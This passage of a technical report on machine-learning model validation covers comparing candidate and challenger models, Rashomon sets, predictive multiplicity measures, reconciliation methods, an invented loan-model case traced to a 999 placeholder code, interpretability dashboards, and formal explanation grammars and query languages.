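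In one example, the team wanted a classifier of poisonous mushrooms to work without colour data. They trained a decision tree to predict a mushroom's colour from its other features and gave the classifier that prediction. This new version made more errors on 2,000 test mushrooms than the original, which was given the true colours. The team selected the mushrooms that only the original had classified correctly and found that most were white. The tree had not predicted white for any of them. These discordant cases revealed a fault in the data preparation, a kind of fault that Hong's practitioners had found hard to separate from faults in the model.

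The same method can compare a model with itself before and after a change. A classifier assigned historical plays to genres using five features of their language. The team slightly raised and lowered one feature at a time and measured accuracy again. Accuracy hardly changed for two of the features. For one of these, "person property", the model corrected 20% of its original errors but made new ones that cancelled out the corrections in the accuracy score. Judging by accuracy alone, one would usually conclude that the model was not sensitive to either feature.

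A third example compared three models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. One scored best on every overall measure. It was about equally accurate for white and African-American defendants, but when it was wrong, it tended to predict that white defendants would not reoffend and that African-American defendants would. It also identified none of the African-American women who went on to reoffend, while the other two models were more balanced. The test set had only about 1,230 people, so there may have been few such women. Still, anyone who compared only the overall scores would have missed the pattern.

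These examples show what a skilled user can do with Boxer. But the user must decide which features and groups to examine, so the examples do not show how often users would find a fault they were not already looking for.

### Describing the difference with rules

An algorithm can do part of this search. The validator runs both models on a large set of cases and labels each case "agree" or "disagree". She then trains a small decision tree to predict the label from the features. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "under 25 and no credit history", and the share of disagreements among the cases that fit it shows how well the rule describes the difference between the models. In the mushroom example, this method would probably have identified "white" immediately.

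The labels do not depend on outcomes, so this also works for refused applicants. Separating the two directions of disagreement helps, because the applicants whom only the candidate refuses may have little in common with those whom only the challenger refuses. If the models disagree on 8% of cases, a tree that always predicts "agree" is 92% accurate, so accuracy is a poor guide to the tree's usefulness. The tree is useful if some of its rules pick out groups with far more than 8% disagreement. As with slices, the validator should confirm these rules on fresh cases.

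Rules that describe where two models disagree do not show which model is wrong. Where outcomes are known, the validator can adapt a slice search such as Slice Finder to look for the groups in which the candidate's average loss exceeds the challenger's by the most.

### The Rashomon set

So far the challenger has been a particular model that somebody had a reason to choose. But a developer who changes the random seed or a training setting often gets another model with nearly the same score. The Rashomon set is the collection of all such models. It takes its name from Akira Kurosawa's film of 1950, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. For a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ and a margin $\epsilon$, the set is

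$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $f^*$ is the best model in the class. If the smallest possible loss is 0.20 and the margin is 0.01, every model with a loss of 0.21 or less belongs.

Which models count as nearly as good as the best depends on the class of models as well as on the performance margin allowed. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of model to identify which object in a driving scene had caused a car's action, and kept every model that performed at least 95% as well as the best of its kind. All 100 gradient-boosting models qualified, but only 32 of 116 neural networks did. The models' explanations disagreed significantly within both sets.

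Researchers can list the whole set of good models for some simple model classes, such as small decision trees. *VAR* (Iin, 2025) presents a tool for plotting such a set, with 152 trees in its example. Researchers can't list every good neural network, so they train many and keep the good ones. This finds only part of the set, and the models it misses may behave differently from those it finds.

Predictive multiplicity means that models in the set give different predictions for the same case. Its two standard measures are ambiguity and discrepancy. For $n$ cases and a baseline model $f$, usually the best one,

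$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{g \in \mathcal{R}_\epsilon} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ne f(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{g \in \mathcal{R}_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) \ne f(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the predictions differ and 0 otherwise. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction changes under at least one model in the set. Discrepancy is the largest share that changes when a single model replaces the baseline. Suppose a bank has three alternatives to its model. On 1,000 applicants, they change 30, 40 and 25 decisions, and no two of them change the same person's decision. Ambiguity is 9.5%, because 95 applicants would get a different answer from some model. Discrepancy is 4%, because no single switch affects more than 40 of them.

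For yes-or-no predictions, the error rates limit how often two models can disagree. Whenever they disagree, one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of cases, while two that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40%. Ambiguity can be higher still, because each alternative model may change the predictions for different cases.

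The choice of model also affects which features matter. Model class reliance is the range of a feature's importance over the whole set:

$$\text{MCR}_j = \Bigl[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}_\epsilon} PI_j(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}_\epsilon} PI_j(f)\Bigr]$$

where $PI_j(f)$ can be the permutation importance of feature $j$ for model $f$. If the range for age starts well above zero, no good model of this class can do without it. If the range starts at zero and the candidate is near the top, the candidate relies heavily on something that it could give up at little cost. Near-duplicates such as monthly and annual income need measuring as a group here too, since a good model can ignore either one but not both.

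### How much do near-equal models disagree?

The most detailed evidence in medicine comes from Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They trained 50 models for each combination of five sets of medical images and four types of neural network. The 50 models differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. They trained another 500 models to compare network sizes, for a total of 1,500.

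Accuracy varied by up to 16% within a combination, but a model's score on the validation images was a poor predictor of its score on the test images. This is expected if the models are about equally good, because most of the difference in their scores is then luck. Choosing the model with the highest validation score would therefore have been little better than choosing at random.

To check whether the models were equally good, Lockfisch and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for each error rate. In all combinations except one, no model was distinguishable from the best. However, this method is conservative, as they acknowledge, and some datasets were small. With 78 breast ultrasound images for validation, the method could hardly distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 20%.

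McNemar's test found more differences. For one type of network on abdominal scans, only 12.2% of the alternatives were indistinguishable from the best model on the test images. Some of this is also luck, because the best of 50 models tends to look better than it is. But every combination had some models that the test could not distinguish from the best, so the data never identified a single best model.

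The share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. Measures like this, and like ambiguity, can only grow as researchers train more models, because one dissenting model is enough to count. Lockfisch and colleagues therefore also use a measure based on the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about an image. If $n_c$ of $M$ models predict class $c$, this chance is

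$$\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{M(M-1)}$$

If 40 of 50 models call a growth malignant and 10 call it benign, two different models picked at random have a 67% chance of agreeing. If the split is 49 to 1, the chance is 96%. Both cases add equally to ambiguity, the share of cases on which any of the models disagree, even though a doctor would want to know how the models split.

Larger networks reduced disagreement when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images with full agreement rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and overall agreement hardly changed. Yet 5.2% of the images moved between full agreement and some disagreement, so an upgrade can change which patients have uncertain diagnoses even when average accuracy and agreement stay about the same.

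Forecasting models can disagree even more visibly. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity*, Albini, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained 19 types of model on 11 datasets, using ten random seeds and several settings, and kept the models whose validation error was within 5% of the best. Of the 173 models left for the price of Bitcoin, 75 predicted a rise over the following week and 98 predicted a fall. That may only mean that none of them could forecast the price. But of the 332 models left for electricity demand in Queensland, 165 put the next peak in the evening and 167 put it on the following morning, and a power company would prepare differently for each.

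Albini and colleagues chose these forecasts as illustrations, so the averages are better evidence. On average across the datasets, at least one model predicted a rise and another a fall for 80% of the forecast steps. This figure again depends on the most extreme models. In a typical step, about 20% of the models went against the majority. The average gap between two forecasts was also a poor indicator of whether they moved in the same direction. A validator should therefore compare models on whatever the decision depends on, such as the time of the peak, as well as on the numerical distance between their forecasts.

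### Can near-equal models agree on an explanation?

Models with similarly low error can also differ in their explanations, though not always by much. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four features, trained five types of model that all had low error, and calculated SHAP values for each. All five models ranked the number of credit inquiries first and length of credit history second, as in the true formula. The order changed only for the last two features, whose true values were 24 and 25. Li nevertheless takes the differences between the models' SHAP values as evidence that no single explanation can be trusted.

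The formula was simple and its features were independent. When features are correlated, one can more easily replace another in equally good models, so the models' explanations could differ more.

Li proposes combining many explanations. A language model writes 50 in words, each from a different prompt and repeatedly revised in light of prediction errors. The method then splits them into separate claims and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations. In the simulation, the resulting feature ranking correlated at 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for SHAP. On a dataset of bank customers, predictions guided by the explanations were 92.1% accurate, compared with 90.2% for the best entry in a public competition. Having many explanations seems to have contributed little, since ten gave an accuracy of 91.8%.

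A majority vote across near-equal models has a serious drawback for validation. Li calls an explanation faithful if it is close to the true relationships in the data, but a validator needs to know what one particular model does. If only the candidate relies on an applicant's postcode, the vote would discard the fact the validator is looking for. A vote is more useful as a standard of comparison, because a feature that matters to the candidate and to hardly any of its rivals is worth investigating.

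### Removing the disagreement

Another response is to edit the models until they agree. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) tested three ways of doing this on four datasets about people, including one on reoffending. For each dataset they kept the 25 models with the lowest validation error and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

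Their most effective method is pairwise reconciliation. It works as follows:

1. Find the two models whose predicted probabilities differ most on the validation data.
2. Collect the cases in which one model's prediction is higher than the other's by more than a set amount.
3. Use the known outcomes to see which of the two models does worse on these cases.
4. Shift that model's predictions towards both the outcomes and the average prediction of all 25 models.
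5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the error, apply it to new cases on which the same two models disagree in the same direction, and repeat.

The size of the shift is

$$z = \lambda(\bar y - \bar f) + (1-\lambda)(\bar m - \bar f)$$

where $\bar f$ is the worse model's average prediction for these cases, $\bar y$ is the share with a positive outcome, $\bar m$ is the average prediction of all the models and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If the model predicts a 30% risk of default on average, 45% of the borrowers defaulted and all the models together predict 40%, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ every prediction goes up by 12.5 percentage points.

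Reconciliation made noticeable differences between pairs of models 91–99.8% less frequent. Compared with averaging the original models, it changed accuracy by −0.7% to +2.6%. However, the gap between the predictions and the outcomes of similar people shrank by only 1–5%. Haghighat and colleagues point out that reconciliation cannot correct a bias that all the models share, because such a bias causes no disagreement between them.

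A second method changes the labels of cases that the models, on average, confidently get wrong. This makes sense if the labels are mistakes. But these cases may be the only evidence of a fault all the models share, and relabelling them to match the predictions would destroy that evidence. A validator should examine the disagreements and the shared errors before anyone removes them.

### A warning or a freedom?

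One lesson researchers draw from predictive multiplicity is that some individual decisions are arbitrary. If a bank refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, she can fairly ask why the bank used the model it did. Haghighat and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability". Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato (2026) argue in *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* that such disagreement matters for contesting a decision, because the outcome depended on the choice of model as well as the evidence.

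How much this matters depends on what people are entitled to. Lockfisch and colleagues discuss a philosophical argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is wrong only if some other right requires the decision not to be arbitrary. They think patients arguably have such a right, to consistent treatment based on evidence. A lender might reply that a borderline applicant has no right to a loan, and that any cut-off will leave somebody just below it.

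Not every disagreement between models is arbitrary. Two models can have the same overall accuracy while one is clearly better for young applicants and the other for old ones. If they disagree about a large enough group, the outcomes can show which model is worse for that group, and reconciliation uses them this way. The choice is arbitrary only where the available data cannot settle it, as is usually true for one applicant near the cut-off.

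Developers also have room to choose between models. Heilmann and colleagues describe the view that near-equal models form "a space of possibilities", in which a simpler or fairer model may be almost as accurate. The pneumonia project would be an example, since the readable model of 2015 did slightly better than a random forest. If a bank's model refuses too many good applicants from one group and a near-equal model does not, the bank cannot easily argue that accuracy requires those refusals.

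This freedom is real but easy to overstate. A 5% margin may be trivial to a researcher but expensive for a lender. A model that looks fairest among hundreds will also look that way partly by chance, so the developer needs to confirm its fairness on fresh data.

The two lessons are compatible because they apply at different times. Before deployment, the developer can use the freedom to pick a better model. After deployment, some people's results will still depend on which model was picked, and the organisation can send those cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this by letting groups of two, five or ten models make a prediction only when all of them agreed. In most combinations, the remaining predictions were more stable and more often right. However, doctors must handle the cases where the models disagree, and the hospital must run several models.

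### When the models agree

Agreement between models is limited evidence that they are right, because they can share the same faults. On the chest X-rays, all the models gave the same wrong diagnosis for some images, so requiring unanimity did not remove these errors. All 50 models in each combination had the same training images, the same labels and nearly the same starting weights, so they were likely to share some faults. The neural network and logistic regression in the pneumonia project were very different kinds of model, but the logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern from the records and the network almost certainly had too.

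Challengers are therefore most useful when they differ from the candidate in the part the validator suspects. If she suspects the learning algorithm, she can compare the candidate with a model trained on the same data using another algorithm. If she suspects the records, she needs a model trained on records from a hospital that treats its patients differently. If she suspects one feature, she can use a model trained without it. Retraining the candidate fifty times with new random seeds mostly shows how much its predictions depend on chance.

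## How do the three levels work together on one problem?

Comparing two models can show where one of them fails, but a validator usually needs features and single cases to work out why. In this invented example, a bank wants to replace its current loan model, B, with a new one, A. Both predict each borrower's risk of default, and the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.30. A validator runs both models on 1,000 past borrowers. She counts a prediction as right if it would have led the bank to accept a borrower who repaid or refuse one who defaulted.

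### Two models with the same score

Each model is right about 850 of the 1,000 borrowers. Both are right about 780 and both are wrong about 80, while A alone is right about 70 and B alone about another 70. McNemar's test statistic is therefore 0, and neither model looks better. Yet the choice of model changes the prediction for 140 borrowers, or 14% of the total.

The validator takes the 70 borrowers whom only B gets right as her symptom set and compares their features with everyone else's. The biggest difference is in "months since last missed payment". Its value is 999 for 42 of the 70 (60%), but for only 78 of the other 930 (8%). Since 999 months is 83 years, she asks the people who prepare the data what it means. They tell her that the software looks up each applicant's payment history and writes 999 when the lookup fails. She then counts the borrowers with and without this code separately:

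| Borrowers | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 with the code | 60 | 6 | 42 | 12 | 55% | 85% |
| 880 without it | 720 | 64 | 28 | 68 | 89.1% | 85% |
| All 1,000 | 780 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 85% | 85% |

B classifies 36 more borrowers correctly than A among those with the code, and A classifies 36 more correctly among the rest, so their totals are equal. For the 120 borrowers with the code, McNemar's statistic is 36²/48 = 27. If the models were equally accurate on this group, a value this high would occur about one time in five million. The validator picked the group because it stood out, but even a strict correction for checking 1,000 feature values would leave a p-value of about 0.0002. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, although its size may be exaggerated, so she should measure it again on new borrowers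 with the code.

B is correct for 85% of borrowers with the code, the same as for everyone else, so these borrowers are not unusually hard to predict.

### One borrower

She now looks at one of the 42, a borrower who defaulted. Model A's average prediction is 0.20. For this borrower, SHAP attributes −0.15 to months since last missed payment, +0.09 to existing debt and −0.02 to everything else, which brings the predicted risk down to 0.12. He would have got the loan under model A, it seems mainly because of the failed lookup.

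Model A may have learned the sensible pattern that borrowers are safer the longer they have gone without missing a payment, but it may be treating 999 as an extremely long clean record.

To test this, the validator changes 999 to 24 and reruns A with everything else unchanged. The predicted risk rises to 0.34, and A's decision changes to a refusal. She could not have worked this out from the attributions, since removing the −0.15 would give a risk of 0.27, which is still below the cut-off. The two results differ because an attribution compares the feature's value with a mixture of other people's values, while the rerun compares 999 with 24 for this one borrower.

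The rerun proves that A's decision about him depended on the code, but not that 24 is the right value, since nobody knows his payment history. If he had gone ten years without missing a payment, a low prediction might have been reasonable. It is therefore worth trying several realistic values for him, and then for the other 41. If the code makes A too optimistic, nearly all of the 42 should be defaulters whom A would have accepted, which she can check against the outcomes she already has. The best test would be to find the real payment histories of all 120 by hand and run A on those.

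None of this explains why A has the fault. If the code had been common in A's training data, a flexible model could have learned how often such borrowers default. More likely, the code was rare then, perhaps because the lookup started failing later. Counting the 999s in the training data would help settle this, and the right repair depends on the answer. If the lookup broke recently, the bank should fix it. If it has always failed for some people, the developers should mark those people's histories as missing and retrain A.

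### Evidence and guesses

Some of these steps establish a fact about the models, while others only suggest what to test next.

| Step | What it establishes | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Compare total scores | The models are equally accurate on these 1,000 borrowers | Whether they fail on the same kinds of borrower |
| Compare the symptom set with the rest | The code is much more common where only B is right | Whether the code causes A's errors |
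| Calculate attributions for one borrower | SHAP gives the coded feature the largest attribution | What A would predict with a realistic value |
| Change 999 to 24 and rerun A | A's decision about this borrower depends on the code | Whether the same is true of the others |
| Run A on the real histories of all 120 | How many of A's errors go away without the code | How a retrained model would behave |

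If a repair raised A's accuracy to 85% among borrowers with the code and changed nothing else, A would be right about 102 of them and 784 of the others, for a total accuracy of 88.6%, clearly better than B's 85%. This is only a forecast, because retraining can change predictions for other borrowers too. The bank could get the same 88.6% on these 1,000 cases without repairing A, by using B for applicants with the code and A for everyone else. That would be a reasonable stopgap while the developers work on A, provided the pattern holds on fresh cases.

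### What one level would have missed

A validator who only compared models could have found the group by studying the discordant cases, but might then have rejected A for a fault the bank could repair. Comparison would also have failed if B had made the same error with the code, because both models would then have been wrong about the 42 borrowers.

Feature rankings would have given little warning. Suppose months since last missed payment ranks sixth by average size of attribution, because a shift of 0.15 for only 120 borrowers averages 0.018 overall. Permutation importance has a further problem, because shuffling the column may add errors by giving the code to borrowers who did not have it, but removes some by taking it away from most of those who did. The average curve would not have helped either, since it would show risk falling as the months go up, as experts expect.

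Searching for slices with high error would have worked much better, because A is wrong about 45% of borrowers with the code and 11% of the others. But the result depends on how the program divides the values into ranges. If it put the code in the same range as 300 borrowers with genuinely long clean records, the error rate for that range would be only about 21%.

Reading single cases could have revealed the fault quickly, but only with luck. A random sample of 20 borrowers has a 42% chance of missing all 42 affected ones, and finding one would not show how many others there were.

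### Starting from another level

In the example, the validator went from the models to the features to a single case. She could also have started with a strange explanation of one default, changed the value, and then counted how many borrowers had the same code. Or she could have noticed a spike at 999 in the feature's distribution and compared error rates on either side of it. Either way, she would still need B to find out whether these borrowers were hard to predict.

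*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes three real investigations that took different approaches. All three used the same program, which lets people edit cases, plot features and compare two models.

In the first example, a researcher at a large technology company wanted to know how different features affected the predictions of a model already in use, but began by editing individual cases. The researcher then moved on to profiles and noticed that one feature's curve was completely flat for every case, although the feature should have had a significant effect. This suggested that the model was not using the feature at all, though a flat profile can have other causes. The researcher read the code and found a bug, present for some time, that stopped the feature from reaching the deployed model.

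The second started when a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's health measurement from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher. Plotting the training data showed that, for this version only, the later measurement was almost always higher than the earlier one. A bug had swapped the two, so the model, as the engineer put it, "was just solving a different problem." Scores on held-out data had looked reasonable because the same faulty code had prepared both the training and test data.

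The third also started with single cases. MIT students trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions on whether to search or frisk the people they stopped, using a public dataset of more than 150,000 encounters. For each case, the program can find the most similar real case with the opposite prediction. Apart from date and time, the two cases often differed only in the officer. The students had not planned to study the officers, but they concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race.

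The pairs show that changing the officer could change the prediction. They are weaker evidence that the officer mattered most, because of how the program measures similarity. For a categorical feature, the distance between two different values is the probability that two random cases share a value. With many officers, this probability is small, so two cases that differ only in the officer count as nearly identical. A difference in gender counts for much more. The search was therefore likely to find pairs that differed only in the officer. Measuring each feature's importance across the whole dataset would have been a better basis for the students' conclusion.

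Wexler and colleagues chose these examples to present their own program, so the examples don't show how often such investigations succeed. But the proof often came from a different place than the clue, and in the first two investigations it came from reading code.

### When two views of a case conflict

Wexler and colleagues also examine one case at all three levels. They compare a neural network with a linear model on 500 people from census data, and pick a person who earns at least $50,000 according to the linear model but not the network. This person has a capital gain of $3,411, and the network's score for a high income is 0.336. Raising the gain to $20,000 lifts the score to 0.991, so higher gains seem to make the network predict a higher income.

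But the most similar person for whom the network predicts a high income has no capital gain. That person is also slightly younger and works longer hours, which could explain the difference. The profile gives a better explanation. It shows that the network predicts a lower income for people with a small capital gain than for people with none or a large one, while the linear model's prediction only rises with the gain. About 90% of people in the data have a gain of zero, so the network seems to have learned to treat zero as weak evidence about income.

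Someone could have got the wrong idea about small gains by only editing the case, or about large gains by only looking at the similar person. The dip for small gains may reflect a real pattern rather than a fault, but Wexler and colleagues do not test this.

### Tools that show several levels at once

A validator can do all of this with separate programs, but it is slow to move the same cases and models between them. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, argue that isolated explanations are easy to misunderstand, and that people should see complementary ones together. Their paper compares several dashboards for this purpose. The four below cover different combinations of levels:

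| Tool | Single cases | Features | Comparing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | Editing, similar cases with another prediction, profiles | Distributions, average curves, scores for slices | Two models |
| InterpretML | Attributions | Importance, average curves | Several models |
| modelStudio | Attributions, profiles | Distributions, importance, average curves | One model per dashboard |
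| Arena | Attributions, profiles | Distributions, importance, average curves, fairness | Several models |

The What-If Tool comes closest to what the loan example requires. The validator could use it to plot A's predictions against B's, select borrowers on whom the models disagree, change 999 to 24 and rerun both. The tool can also break down scores by one feature or by two together. It can handle about 100,000 table rows on an ordinary laptop.

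Its default settings could still hide the fault. It can sort features by how many values are missing, but it would not count 999 as missing because 999 is a number. It also draws each profile at ten equally spaced points between the lowest and highest values. If the months ran from 0 to 999, nine of the ten points would be at 111 months or more, where there may be hardly any real borrowers. The user can choose a narrower range, but would first have to notice the problem.

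The tool is also no longer well maintained. According to RepositoryStats, its latest release was in October 2021, and the last code change recorded by Ecosyste.ms was in September 2024. The release notes for TensorBoard, the Google dashboard that included it, describe it as "unsupported" and direct users to a successor, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*. LIT works with text and images as well as tables. In July 2026, its latest version was still Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024).

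Of the four, InterpretML is the most clearly maintained. *InterpretML* (2019) describes a single interface for training readable models and explaining black boxes. InterpretML (2026) released version 0.7.7 in March, with faster predictions and a partly rewritten display. According to Baniecki and colleagues, the dashboard is fully customisable and can compare many models at once, but it does not generate the analysis automatically, which could put off inexperienced users.

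modelStudio does the opposite. One line of code produces a complete dashboard as a web page, as Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *modelStudio*, explain. The validator can save this page and send it to a doctor or loan officer, who can switch between cases without installing anything. However, comparing A and B would mean opening two dashboards and looking from one to the other. The package was still available in March 2026, but its latest version dates from February 2023.

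Arena lets the user view several models side by side. The Python version of *DALEX* can send it any of the package's explanations, along with fairness checks and plots of the data. Version 1.8.0 of *DALEX* came out in January 2026, mainly to keep up with changes in other software, but the last fix to Arena in its changelog is from February 2023. The R version of Arena, which Piątyszek and Biecek (2020) describe in *arenar*, has not changed since October 2020. A related R package, DALEXtra, compares two or more models and writes an automatic report, and its *NEWS* lists an update in January 2026.

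A tool can show several levels on one screen without connecting them. Schuler (2025) presents a program in *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* that trains several models, selects the one with the lowest error and explains only that one. It uses LIME or SHAP for single cases and a measure of each feature's overall influence. In the loan example, it would have explained only whichever of A and B had the slightly lower error, although their disagreements were the best clue.

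Schuler's example also shows why it helps to explain both single cases and the whole dataset. For two passengers on the Titanic, LIME gave sex as one of the two main influences on predicted survival, but over the whole dataset, sex was among the least influential features. The overall ranking may be low because the program splits sex into two yes-or-no columns and varies them separately, which can create impossible combinations, such as a passenger marked both male and female. A user who saw only that ranking might have removed one of the most useful features from the model.

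With these tools, users have to notice and explain such conflicts themselves. Paterakis and colleagues list questions that people ask about models, including how a feature's importance for one case compares with its importance overall, and whether the same features matter in different models. For both questions, they suggest only a dashboard. They also reviewed the available software and found no tool that automatically guides users to the cause of a problem in the data, the model or the training. In the loan example, any of the four dashboards could have helped the validator notice the 999s, but she would still have had to ask someone what they meant.

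## Can the combined practice be written down as a formal procedure?

With the dashboards, the validator decides what to look at next, what counts as a fault and when to stop. A formal procedure would settle some of these choices in advance, so that two validators testing the same model would run similar checks and a third person could see what they had done. Researchers have designed formal languages for combining explanations, and US bank supervisors have published guidance on how banks should organise validation.

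### A grammar of explanations

Baniecki and colleagues, who compared the dashboards, did so in a paper whose main subject is a grammar for sequences of explanations. They first sort explanations by what they describe (one case, a model or the data) and by how they describe it. "Parts" means how much each feature matters, "profile" means how something changes along with a feature, and "distribution" means how common each value is. Their rules use 17 methods, which fill seven of the nine combinations:

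| | Parts | Profile | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instance** | Attributions from SHAP, LIME or a similar method | Ceteris paribus profile | None |
| **Model** | Permutation, leave-one-feature-out or SHAP importance | Partial dependence, accumulated local effects, SHAP dependence | None |
| **Data** | Correlations between pairs of features, network diagrams | Scatter plots, mosaic plots | Histograms, box plots, bar plots |

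The "model" row describes one model over a whole dataset, so it corresponds to this report's feature level. The data row involves no model, but it can show whether the training data contained many cases like the one in question.

The grammar is a set of replacement rules, like those linguists use to describe which strings of words form a sentence. Here are the main rules for an analysis that starts with a single case, with the symbols renamed to make them easier to read:

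```
start                →  case-analysis  |  model-analysis  |  data-analysis

case-analysis        →  CASE PARTS, after-case-parts

after-case-parts     →  CHOOSE FEATURE, CASE PROFILE, after-case-profile, after-case-parts
                     |  MODEL PARTS, after-model-parts, after-case-parts
                     |  nothing

after-case-profile   →  DISTRIBUTION, after-case-profile
                     |  MODEL PROFILE, after-model-profile, after-case-profile
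                     |  nothing

after-model-profile  →  DATA PROFILE, after-data-profile, after-model-profile
                     |  DISTRIBUTION, after-model-profile
                     |  nothing
```

A comma means "followed by" and a vertical bar means "or". The steps in capitals are explanations, except for choosing a feature. The user picks a method for each explanation from the matching cell of the table. She keeps replacing the lower-case names until only capitals remain.

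### Six questions about a footballer

The paper's main example is a model that estimates footballers' market values from a video game's data. It values Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million, and the user asks six questions about this estimate:

| Question | Explanation | Rule that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors influence his estimated value most? | Attributions | *case-analysis* |
| What if he were younger or older? | Ceteris paribus profile for age | *after-case-parts*, first option |
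| How many players are his age? | Histogram | *after-case-profile*, first option |
| Does age affect other players' values in the same way? | Partial dependence curve | *after-case-profile*, second option |
| How does value vary with age in the original data? | Plot of average value by age | *after-model-profile*, first option |
| Which features matter most across all players? | Permutation importance | *after-case-parts*, second option |

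The user then replaces every remaining name with "nothing", which ends the dialogue.

Each answer prompts the next question. According to the attributions, age is the only feature that lowers Ronaldo's value, so the user looks at the age profile and finds that the estimate more than triples between the least and most favourable ages. The histogram shows that most players in the data are younger than he is, so the model may be unreliable at his age. On the average curve, value falls about fivefold with age. But that curve holds skills fixed, and young players probably have lower skills, so the user turns to the original data.

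In the loan example, the same sequence could have led the validator from one borrower's attributions to the spike at 999.

### What the grammar settles

The grammar's rules determine which kinds of explanation may come next. After a ceteris paribus profile, for example, the user may look at a histogram, an average curve, the profile of another feature or the importance of all features, or stop. A program can work out these paths in advance and offer the right plots, which was one of the grammar's purposes. An ordinary flow chart could express the same sequences, because each repeating rule puts its repetition at the end.

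Some of the restrictions are hard to justify. An analysis that starts with feature importance can never move on to a single case, although the validator in the loan example went from features to a borrower. An analysis that starts with the data can never move on to the model. Attributions for a case can appear only once, at the start, so comparing two borrowers takes two analyses. The rules also exclude some screens from the paper's own user study, screens that showed two kinds of attribution for the same patient.

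The grammar also deliberately omits a symbol for a second model. Baniecki and colleagues use the Rashomon idea for different explanations of one model, though they note that the term usually refers to different models. As a result, the grammar can express only two of the five steps in the loan example, calculating attributions and rerunning the model with a changed value. It cannot express comparing scores, comparing a symptom set with the other cases, or running the model on corrected records.

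The grammar also contains no test that a model can fail. The user's next step depends on the kind of explanation she has just seen, not on what it showed. She has the same options whether a profile shows predicted risk rising or falling as debt increases. The paper mentions performance scores among its methods for describing a model, but the rules have no symbol for them, and none of the six questions about Ronaldo checks whether €38 million is a good estimate.

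There is no stopping rule either. The user may end the analysis after any explanation, or even before the first, since the rules allow an empty data analysis. These gaps matter little when somebody is only exploring a model, but they matter more in an external audit, for which Baniecki and colleagues also recommend their approach, because an auditor could follow every rule and still have no grounds for approving or rejecting the model.

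### A query language that can compare two models

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *i-Algebra*, take a different approach. Their users explain neural networks by writing queries in the style of SQL, the standard language for databases. The language has five operators:

- **Identity** gives ordinary attributions for one input. The researchers use Shapley values, which compare the input with a baseline such as a blank image.
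- **Projection** gives attributions inside a window that the user selects, after replacing everything outside it with the baseline.
- **Selection** gives attributions at an earlier layer of the network. It cuts the network off at that layer and retrains the connections to the output.
- **Join** takes a weighted average of the attributions for two inputs of the same class, to highlight what matters for both.
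- **Anti-join** explains two inputs of different classes by using each as the baseline for the other, to highlight what separates them.

Users can combine most of these, for example by asking which pixels inside a window matter at the third layer. Selection requires access to the network's internals, so users can't apply it to a model that a vendor keeps secret.

Anti-join can also take one input and two models, which the grammar cannot do. For models $f$ and $f'$, the researchers replace the usual Shapley difference for feature $i$ with

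$$\mathbb{E}_S\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f'(x_S)\bigr]$$

where $x_S$ is the input with the features in $S$ kept and the rest set to the baseline. They describe the result as the difference between the feature's contributions to the two predictions, but the formula measures something else. Suppose neither model uses feature $i$, and $f$ always predicts 0.2 more than $f'$. The formula gives the feature 0.2, although it contributes nothing to either prediction. A validator would do better to calculate the attributions for each model separately and subtract them, which gives zero here.

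The researchers tested anti-join with 50 workers on a crowdsourcing website. Two networks disagreed about 946 test photographs. One network classified 261 of them correctly and the other 565. The workers had to decide which network was right about 50 of these photographs, and their accuracy was about 30% higher with anti-join than with separate attributions for each network. That is a large improvement, but people can often see what a photograph shows, whereas nobody can tell from an application form whether the applicant will repay.

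The results for other tasks were mixed. Workers became about 26% more accurate at spotting images altered to fool the network, but their average time per task rose from 60 to 304 seconds. They also reviewed training images that an automatic tampering detector had misjudged, and judged 59% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Baniecki and colleagues point out that participants used only one specific query for each task, so the study shows little about whether people can build useful analyses by combining queries.

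Neither language covers all three levels. The grammar covers cases and features but only for one model, while i-Algebra can compare two models but only on individual inputs. A newer query language, *ReasonX* (2026), lets users add their own background knowledge to questions about decision trees. To use it on a black box, a validator would need a tree that imitates the model, and the answers would strictly apply to the tree.

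### What a fuller protocol would need

A validation protocol needs claims that somebody fixes before seeing the results, a threshold for each claim and a record of every check. For the loan model, a bank might write down the following:

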